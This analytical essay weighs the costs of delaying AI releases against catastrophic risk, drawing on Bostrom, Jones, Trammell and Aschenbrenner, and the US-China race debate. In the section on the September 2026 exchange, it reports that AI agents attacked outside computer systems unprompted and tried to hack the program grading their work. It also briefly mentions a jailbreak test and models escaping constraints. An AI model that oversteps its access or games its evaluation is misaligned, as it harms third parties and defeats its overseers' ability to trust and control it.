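*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *d*(1 − *p*₁)

Here *p*₀ is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happens now, *p*₁ the probability if it happens after the delay, and *d* the share of people who die while waiting. The term in brackets is there because some of those people would have died in the catastrophe anyway. For example, if the risk after a year's delay is still 20 percent, the delay needs to have reduced it by only 0.6 percentage points. The formula ignores the year of ordinary life that everyone else has during the delay, which is tiny compared with the life they stand to gain.

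Whether a delay can achieve this depends on how fast safety improves. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year would then lower a 20 percent risk to 18 percent, which is more than three times the necessary reduction. If the risk started at 5 percent, the wait would remove only half a point, and it would be better to launch today. The break-even point is a starting risk of about 7 percent. If nobody makes the system safer during the delay, waiting would not be worthwhile at any starting risk.

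The assumption that AI would end death matters a great deal. If AI instead prevented only a tenth of deaths and gave each person it saved ten more years, a year's delay would mean that 0.075 percent of the population lost ten years of life each, whereas in a catastrophe everybody would lose about 40 years on average. To offset the loss from the delay, it would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. A delay has to reduce the risk by less when AI's benefits are smaller, so a developer who wants to show that delay does great harm has to show that its technology would save a great many lives.

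Counting future generations also favours delay, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If civilisation could last for billions of years and spread to other stars, a year's delay would lose an enormous number of possible lives. Extinction would lose far more, because it would remove all of those billions of years rather than one. Bostrom concluded that, for someone who wants as much total happiness as possible, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The same reasoning is a strong argument against a permanent ban, if the ban kept civilisation from ever growing.

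Few governments reason this way. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant pointed out that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now or to foreigners alive today. An international body could hardly ignore foreigners. Whether it should also count people who don't yet exist is a moral question that its technical staff couldn't settle. The answer can change the acceptable delay from months to millions of years.

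### Bostrom's patient

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people now alive. He thinks humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, but he finds the surgery comparison closer because someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe.

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If AI permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Launching gives the longer expected life if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone. This is true whenever *x* is below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to each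 life, *x* would have to be below 33 percent.

These limits are startling, but they say nothing against a delay, because the only alternative to launching now is never launching. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long to wait when safety research keeps lowering the risk. Here are some of the results:

| Yearly fall in remaining risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
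|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the danger is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. If it hardly improves, people die during the wait and little is gained.

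The table exaggerates the cost of short delays, however. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, because a constant rate of 1 in 40 gives an average of 40 more years. The actual rate is about 0.75 percent, since most people now alive are decades from death. The best waiting time comes from the formula

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's death rate gives a wait of eight months. The actual death rate gives about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age, but eight months is much too short. With a 5 percent risk that falls by half each year, the wait lengthens from seven months to more than two years. Some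 of the "launch now" entries stay the same, including the one for a 5 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year.

Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best wait. With Bostrom's own death rate, discounting the future by 3 percent a year lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

Bostrom's most useful suggestion for reviewers is to pause just before release. Researchers can learn much more about a dangerous system once they have it in front of them, so a month of delay at that point should improve safety more than a month of delay years earlier. In one of the paper's scenarios, which begins with a finished system, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, then at 25 percent for a year, and more slowly after that. If the starting risk is 20 percent,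 the best pause is 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is a reason to review models before release rather than stop their training, but only if the developer can stop anyone from stealing or misusing the finished system during the pause.

Testing is also better than a pause of fixed length, because reviewers can release a safe system early and hold back a dangerous one. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, they shorten the average wait by two years and raise the risk slightly. Both outcomes are better on balance than a fixed pause, if whoever decides is willing to act on the results.

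The best date also differs from person to person. Old and sick people have less time to wait, so on this reasoning they should usually want an earlier launch than healthy young people. Not all of them agree. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who gives his age as 58, worries that AI may kill him before he is 65 and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent.

Bostrom says that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

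### How much risk is wealth worth?

Bostrom's results come mostly from longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk people should accept if AI mainly makes them richer. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, which economists call the curvature of utility and Jones writes as γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount of welfare. When γ is 2 or more, each doubling adds less than the one before, and no amount of money can raise welfare above a certain ceiling.

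In Jones's first calculation, AI makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Official American figures for the value of a life imply that a year of an average person's life is worth about $250,000, or six times what that person spends in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer. In the calculation, the best choice is to use the AI until the ratio reaches ten, when 10 percent growth only just makes up for a 1 percent risk of extinction. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra spending loses value as people get richer. With γ at 1, it takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ at 2, it takes four and a half years and the total risk is 4 percent. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the best choice is never to start using the AI.

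The second calculation treats extinction as a single risk at launch. The table gives the highest risk at which society should still accept the AI. Without AI, the economy grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite wealth, same death rate | Infinite wealth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
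| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The 7.1 percent figure for infinite wealth seems surprisingly low. With γ at 2, an average American already gets six-sevenths of the welfare that money could ever provide, so infinite wealth adds only the last seventh. Ordinary growth would eventually supply much of that seventh anyway. At Jones's discount rate, this halves the advantage of getting it at once, from one-seventh to 7.1 percent.

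Longer lives change the result because their value isn't capped in the way the value of extra wealth is. Jones describes lower death rates as being "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. If AI halves the death rate, people are risking years of life to gain years of life, and they can reasonably accept a much higher risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports Jones on the value of wealth, finding very little tolerance of extinction risk once γ exceeds 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

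Jones doesn't estimate the loss from a single year's delay, but the second calculation can be adapted to do so. If γ is 2 and the AI would bring infinite wealth, the cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay is at most about 0.3 percentage points. If the AI also halved the death rate, the figure would be about 0.7 points. Both are much smaller than the risks in the table, because the table compares having the technology with never having it.

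That difference also matters when Jones gives more weight to the distant future. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls (to 3.1 percent when γ is 2). If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because every later generation lives longer. This result is compatible with *Astronomical Waste*, though the two look opposed, because Bostrom was comparing early technology with late technology, while Jones's planner has no option to wait. A safer system built a few years later would give nearly all the same generations the same long lives.

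Jones acknowledges two further reasons for caution. First, AI seems most likely to be dangerous in the same future in which it makes people vastly richer, so a developer can't combine the most optimistic forecast of the benefits with the mildest forecast of the risk. Second, in the calculation, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk.

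### When waiting is itself dangerous

Delay does more harm if better technology could reduce other dangers the world already faces, such as nuclear war or an artificial pandemic. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish state risk, which builds up while a civilisation stays at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from moving to a new level.

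Total state risk is the yearly danger at each level of technology multiplied by the number of years spent there, summed over all levels. A civilisation that moves through every level twice as fast faces half the total. Stopping is the worst choice, because even a danger of 0.1 percent a year is more likely than not to cause a catastrophe within 700 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. They also argue that richer societies spend more on safety, so danger may rise with technology for a while and then fall. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

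Transition risk gives less reason to hurry. If each new experiment has a fixed chance of ending in disaster, running the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, while never running them avoids it. *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from the newer version, which adds that faster growth increases the total risk if doubling the number of experiments in a year more than doubles the danger.

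Delay also prolongs state risk, the danger that other threats pose for as long as they last. If those threats carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and AI would remove them, a year's delay has to cut the risk of the launch by up to 0.1 percentage points more than the basic condition requires. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) weighs the two kinds of risk this way and finds that accepting a few percent of AI risk could be rational. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of using a model from the danger of building a stronger one. It reports the services customers lose alongside the fall in risk, without converting one into the other.

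But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for speed applies when every technology accelerates together. A reviewer who delayed an AI model would slow one technology while work on vaccines, diplomacy and AI safety continued. They give an example in which protective measures improve as time passes, however fast other technology advances. Speeding up technology can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero, because the dangers arrive before the protection does. Their work is therefore a good argument against stopping progress in general, but a much weaker one against holding back a particular dangerous model.

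### Delaying one model or the whole technology

These calculations concern the arrival of a technology, but a reviewing body would usually be deciding on one model. If people already have a model that is nearly as good, they lose only the difference:

loss = (monthly benefit with the refused model − monthly benefit with the best model available) × months of delay

Suppose that 100,000 people a year develop a certain kind of tumour. Doctors working alone find 80 percent of them early, doctors with an approved model find 90 percent, and doctors with the refused model would find 93 percent. If the refusal lasts six months, doctors find 1,500 fewer tumours early. A developer who compared its model with doctors working alone would put the loss at 6,500. The loss ends as soon as a comparable model from any developer passes the review.

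A model's danger also has to be compared with that of the models already on sale. If criminals can already use a model almost as capable, refusing another one removes little risk. A developer can't fairly ask reviewers to make that comparison for the danger but measure the benefits against a world without AI.

Sometimes the difference is large even though the models look similar. A small improvement could let a model design a working drug that no earlier model could, and test scores might not reveal this ability in advance. A body with authority over every developer could also hold back the whole technology by refusing every model above a certain level of ability. Its members would then have to consider the larger losses that Bostrom and Jones describe, because no other developer could supply the benefit.

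### Defenders without tools

Cyber defence is one of the strongest cases for counting the risks of delay. A model that can find security flaws helps a hospital repair its software, but it also helps a criminal break in. If nobody else has a comparable model, refusing it withholds that help from both. But if criminals or a hostile state have already built, stolen or downloaded one, refusing it withholds that help only from defenders who obey the law.

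Timing matters because repairs are slow. Suppose hospitals need three months to fix the flaws a new model can find, and criminals will get a similar model in six months. If reviewers release the new model to everyone today, criminals have three months to exploit the flaws. If reviewers refuse it until criminals have their own, the hospitals are still exposed for three months, but later. If reviewers release it only to the hospitals today, the hospitals finish their repairs three months before criminals get their model.

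So the argument supports early access for defenders much better than general release. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against compulsory approval, also accepts that early access for cyber defenders is reasonable. The example assumes that hospitals can install the repairs within three months and that nobody leaks the tool. Many organisations with old machines and few technicians would need longer.

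Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes the general form of this problem, in which people remain exposed to existing AI systems when a better one could have protected them. In the scenario where the best pause was 1.3 years at a 20 percent risk, doubling the death rate during the pause shortens the best pause to about seven months. The best pause is therefore shorter when the world is more dangerous, though in that scenario a short pause is still better than none.

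### What AI has delivered so far

The promised benefits are very large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, including medicine that greatly extends healthy life. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group in Washington, cites forecasts by Goldman Sachs and other financial firms that AI could raise the world's GDP by 2 to 10 percent within a few years, though even this paper calls them "incredibly bullish".

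The evidence for actual gains is much weaker. The Cato Institute cites early findings that AI makes workers more productive, especially less skilled ones. But a clerk who drafts letters in half the time adds little to a country's output if the letters wait a week for approval. In November 2026, the UN's scientific panel still considered the economy-wide gains uncertain.

Jones's value of life can be used to compare even the optimistic forecasts with the risk of extinction. If AI raised everyone's spending by 10 percent, a year's delay would cost each person a tenth of a year's spending. A year of life is worth about six years' spending, so that loss equals about one-sixtieth of a year of life. Extinction would take 40 years of life from the average person. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. For a gain of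 2 percent, the figure would be 1 in 12,000. These figures use values for the United States. Poorer people have more to gain from extra money, so a delay would have to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile for them.

Present benefits may still be a poor guide to how much people lose from a delay. If a refusal holds back the whole technology by a year, every later benefit also arrives a year late, including any cures that AI would have produced in 2040. If it holds back one model while its successors arrive on schedule, people lose only what that model would have added in the meantime. Evidence of present benefits is more relevant to the second case than to the first, where reviewers have to rely on forecasts.

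Speed could also make the benefits harder to use well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the last century's events happen ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier. New inventions can arrive faster than governments can decide what to do about them. A delay that gives governments time to prepare therefore has a benefit that an estimate of deaths or GDP would leave out.

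### The case against approval before release

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only after developers had proved them safe, as with drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responds to that idea. It gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved three years after Europeans could buy it, and then took another ten years to approve for high blood pressure and angina. It cites experts who think that this and similar delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and calls the people who died waiting an "invisible graveyard".

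The essay's best argument is that delaying AI could do more harm than delaying any drug. Delaying a heart drug hurts people with heart disease, but delaying a general-purpose model could hold back medicine, computer security and many other fields at once, along with uses nobody had thought of when the reviewers decided. The Cato Institute's paper adds the loss of projects that nobody starts because of the rules, which is the kind of loss Peltzman tried to count for drugs.

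Drugs are an imperfect comparison because, according to the essay, they take 10 to 15 years to reach the market, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. Most of those years are spent on research and trials before the company applies for approval, and the FDA usually decides within about a year. A one-year review could still use up most of a model's useful life. The short life of models also limits the loss from refusing one, since a replacement would soon have arrived anyway.

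Supporters of approval reply that society can recover most of what it loses through delay, but can't recover from a catastrophe. This is broadly right about money and knowledge, because if a discovery comes a year late, people lose only a year's use of it. But deaths during the delay can't be reversed, and if AI would have ended death, a year's delay would mean 62 million deaths that could have been prevented. The better reply is that a catastrophe could kill more than 130 times as many people as die in a year, and would also prevent any later recovery.

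The reply works only when extinction or something close to it is a real possibility. If the worst likely result of releasing a model is a wave of fraud, people can recover from that too, and reviewers can weigh the fraud against the benefits lost to delay.

Recovery also depends on the delay ending. Bostrom compares endless postponement to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, another year of caution may look sensible, especially to people who are neither old nor ill, but after forty such delays roughly half the people now alive would be dead. Competition would normally stop repeated postponement, but Bostrom thinks the risk would be more worrying if a single international body had wide discretion over the timing.

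## Why do some states treat falling behind as a danger in itself, and how good is their evidence?

The estimates of delay discussed so far assume that all countries wait, but governments worry more about waiting while others continue. If reviewers hold back an American model for a year while Chinese developers carry on, Americans lose a year of its benefits and their country may also end up weaker than China. Officials who fear this treat the loss of position as a harm in itself, in addition to the harm to any patients who go without a cure.

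### The case against slowing down alone

The argument starts from the lack of a world government, which scholars of international relations call anarchy. A company can take a dishonest competitor to court, but a state under attack has only its own strength and its allies. Kenneth Waltz concluded in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states must therefore watch their relative strength, because none can be sure how another will use its strength.

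AI matters to this comparison because capable models bring military and economic power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example from its own work in its policy paper *2028* (2026). In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

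Those who fall behind might also be unable to catch up. In most industries, a company that falls behind can copy the leader. But if AI models do most of the work of designing their successors, the developer with the best models improves fastest and the gap grows. In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the common belief among American policymakers that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) wins. AGI means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

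If all this is right, a safety rule that slows only one country puts that country in danger. The degree of danger depends on how long the delay is compared with the country's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that the next rules safety campaigners want, outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, would add perhaps another 1 percent to the burden. If development slowed by that much, American companies would lose less than four days a year. A review that held back every new model for a year would delay them far more.

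A state can also make itself less safe by trying to become safer, a problem the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. When one state acts to protect itself, others feel threatened and arm too, and all of them can end up in more danger even though none wanted a war. In 1978 Robert Jervis added that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition applies to AI, because a model that finds flaws for repair can also find them for attack.

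Because of the dilemma, a large American lead might not make Americans safer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while they still could.

### What each side has put in writing

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, predicted that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military advantages. It recommended removing regulations, building data centres faster, selling American AI to allies and keeping advanced chips from adversaries. But it also supported some safety work, recommending that government scientists test frontier models for national-security dangers and that agencies fund research on controlling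 AI.

Anthropic's paper is more specific about what the United States should fear. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic thinks powerful AI could remove that limit. It also expects AI to speed up weapons development and research on chips and biotechnology, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in many other fields. The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it has left loopholes in those controls, and Chinese developers have caught up or gone ahead.

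Anthropic also argues that a close race would make AI less safe, because companies would release models sooner with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. As evidence that Chinese developers take less care, Anthropic notes that only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures support one part of the rival claim, that a replacement for a refused model could be more dangerous than the original, but they don't show that refusing an American model would cause anyone to build the replacement.

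Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Chip controls also hurt its Chinese competitors. The argument may still be right, but Anthropic's interest is a reason to prefer measurements by people who don't sell models.

Chinese official documents describe the danger differently. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government called for equal emphasis on development and security, said every country has an equal right to develop AI, and condemned attempts to block others through technological monopolies. On this view, American chip controls are a threat to security. Chinese officials also seem to want to use AI throughout factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, not to build AGI as Americans fear, according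 to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. But China's army and security agencies want AI too, so the United States would have reason to worry even if China never tried to build AGI.

In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. It added that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on such risks to appear in an outlet this authoritative. The essay doesn't set policy, but it weakens the argument that Chinese leaders would never see a reason for restraint.

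Many other governments have no hope of leading and fear that the leaders will shut them out. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries had joined none of seven major international efforts to govern AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, could buy. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but the episode showed how easily one government could restrict everyone else's supply. To these countries, an approval body dominated by the leading powers could look like a way for those powers to keep the technology to themselves. They have an interest in seeing the risks of refusal counted, even though they aren't competing for the lead.

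### The exchange of September 2026

By the late summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies wanted a slowdown, while the US government wanted speed. In July, according to IFP, an American policy institute, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers urged the government to prepare to "pace" AI research done by AI systems themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already called China getting ahead the country's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September he went further, saying there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

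On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that tried to answer both groups. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

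The plan had three parts. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with their governments' help. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei emphasised that pacing meant taking enough time to make each model safe, and that training would continue.

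According to Bauschard's summary, Amodei says democracies acting alone can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead, which Amodei, like Bessent, considers a "grave danger". The Chinese projects would take risks that American companies were avoiding, and if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones.

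This limit is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. But in May Anthropic had estimated that American models were "at least several months ahead". If the lead is less than a year, the United States can't gain the extra year by slowing down on its own. It would first have to lengthen its lead or reach an agreement with China. That helps explain why Amodei also asked the US government to stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

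The limit might also be too strict. Anthropic says that Chinese developers keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that slower American progress would therefore slow China as well. In that case,

longest delay without losing the lead = lead ÷ (1 − *s*)

where *s* is the time Chinese developers lose for each month of American delay. With a lead of six months, the United States could slow by six months if *s* is zero and by twelve if *s* is one half. Nobody knows the true value, and it would fall if Chinese developers came to depend less on copying.

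The proposal drew surprising support from Amodei's competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). But Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown.

President Trump rejected the idea within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, adding that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He called the companies' fears a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge over China. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said companies worried about their own models didn't need anyone's permission to slow down.

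Sacks's advice ignores that companies face the same problem Trump sees between countries. A company that slows down alone can lose customers to a competitor, much as a country can lose its lead to a rival. But companies have an authority above them. Congress could bind every American developer at once, while nobody can bind both the United States and China. So the argument from anarchy is weakest against domestic rules that treat competitors equally, and strongest against rules that bind American companies but not their foreign rivals.

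The Chinese government objected to the same essay for nearly the opposite reason. Trump described the campaign as a conspiracy that would benefit China, while China's commerce ministry called it proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, that Amodei admitted the need for China's cooperation while asking for measures to hold China back. Another analyst, Ma Jihua, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). This is a clear example of the security dilemma. Amodei wanted chip controls so that Americans could be careful without falling behind, but Chinese commentators took the controls as evidence that the concern for safety was insincere.

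European governments said halting AI was not an option, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*. Amodei hadn't proposed a halt, and the European Commission joined the call for mandatory testing the same month, so the disagreement may have been smaller than it sounded.

These reactions may not last. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think the Chinese response reflected geopolitics more than a settled position, and could change if Chinese companies saw dangerous behaviour in their own models. The *Qiushi* essay two months later is a small sign that they were right. The two governments had planned talks on AI for September, with Bessent leading the American side. The Center for American Progress, a Washington research group, urged them to discuss pacing at the talks, though it didn't expect a treaty.

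In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei proposed legal limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He still opposed a pause, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not "build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepted that the United States shouldn't let China win a race. But Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so only an international agreement can provide enough time. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause first, to show China that it is serious, and resume only if negotiations fail. Much of the disagreement is over how long safety research will take, because the lead may cover six months but no likely lead would cover ten years.

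### Three dangers of racing

Some critics think racing is more dangerous than coming second. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three ways a race could end badly for the United States. The country could lose, since at most one side can win. It could end up at war. Or the winner could lose control of what it built, in which case both sides would lose.

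The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty. Intelligence agencies can count planes and missiles, but they can't easily measure an AI system, so two governments could each believe they would win a fight. A race would also push both sides to automate military decisions, leaving less time for thought in a crisis. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. Rendall and colleagues concede that this is unlikely for now, because politicians tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think the risk would grow if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

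Racing increases the danger of losing control because it takes time and money away from safety. Developers who skip precautions may finish sooner, and secrecy makes it harder for the two countries to share what they learn about safety. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" because defeat seemed worse. Even a 10 percent risk is more than ten times the reduction in risk that, under the arithmetic of delay, would justify waiting a year.

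Leopold Aschenbrenner, the co-author of *Existential Risk and Growth*, argued the opposite in 2024. He said that if the United States raced ahead, it could later give up part of its lead to work on safety, and use its strong position to negotiate international rules. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China wouldn't attack before the lead became decisive, the American government would choose to give up some of the lead for safety, and whoever held such power at home wouldn't abuse it. The assumption about the government's choice looks the weakest after September 2026, when American companies offered to give up some of the lead and the president told them not to.

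But arguments against racing don't show that a country can safely slow down while its rival speeds up. Rendall and colleagues recognise the danger of falling behind, and recommend joint safety research, which they think could work even if wider agreements fail. Their most useful point for a reviewer is that approval has its own security risk. If each American approval pushes China to hurry, reviewers should count that alongside the risk of falling behind.

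Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and strict controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders don't talk in public as if they were trying to build it first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed the story of this race almost entirely alone. The United States hasn't raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China.

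Some evidence does suggest a race. Anthropic points to tens of billions of dollars in Chinese state spending on AI and chips, and to the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. DeepSeek's founder has long said that the company's goal is AGI, and in 2025 the head of Alibaba began to speak publicly about superintelligence. If the Chinese government were racing, it might also hide it. On balance, China is plainly competing in AI, but there is little evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence before the United States. Rendall and colleagues add that it might start if Americans keep acting as though it already has.

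### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared scores on a combined index of tests and found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from 4 to 14 months. Brookings estimates the lag at "several months or more". In October, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also put the American lead in research at a few months.

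Other figures make the gap look much smaller. The *Global Times* reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead, and that the two countries' models had traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. The matching figure in the 2025 edition came from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings.

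A percentage of such a rating means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If the 2.7 percent gap is on the same scale, with top scores of around 1,500, it amounts to about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. That is useful to know about a chatbot, but it doesn't show how many months China needs to build the same model, or which model is better at finding software flaws.

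The estimates also differ because analysts can usually test only the models that developers release. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and a Chinese developer could hold back a model in the same way, so a comparison of public models could miss either country's best one. Distillation can also make a lead look smaller than it is, because a developer that trains its model on another's answers may score nearly as well without being able to make the next advance alone. Bauschard asks what the lead is meant to measure. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories or better cyber defences, and military advantage depends on those too.

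Measuring the lead by computing power gives yet another result. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A single leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates lets it do research 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is close to the square root of the computing ratio because doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the rate of discovery. On these figures, an American company that let its rival catch up could rebuild a four-month lead in between four and five months. The United States could also match Chinese research with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

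So Parrack concludes that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down. This depends on export controls continuing to work and on China's chips staying scattered among its companies. If the Chinese government pooled them for one project, a single American company would have a much smaller advantage, or none. Parrack also warns that the present lead is largely an illusion if spies can steal the models. Slowing down would give developers time to protect the models, which is one of the side benefits a reviewer should count.

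### What earlier estimates got wrong

American officials have had to estimate a rival's progress on secret weapons before, and historians can now compare those estimates with what the rival was doing.

| Feared weapon | American estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | In 1942, Germany might be as much as a year ahead | Germany never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction; the United States did so in December 1942 |
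| Soviet atomic bomb | In July 1949, the most likely date was mid-1953 | The first test took place in August 1949 |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | In 1949 and 1950, the Soviet Union might get there first | The first Soviet two-stage bomb exploded in November 1955, three years after the American device |
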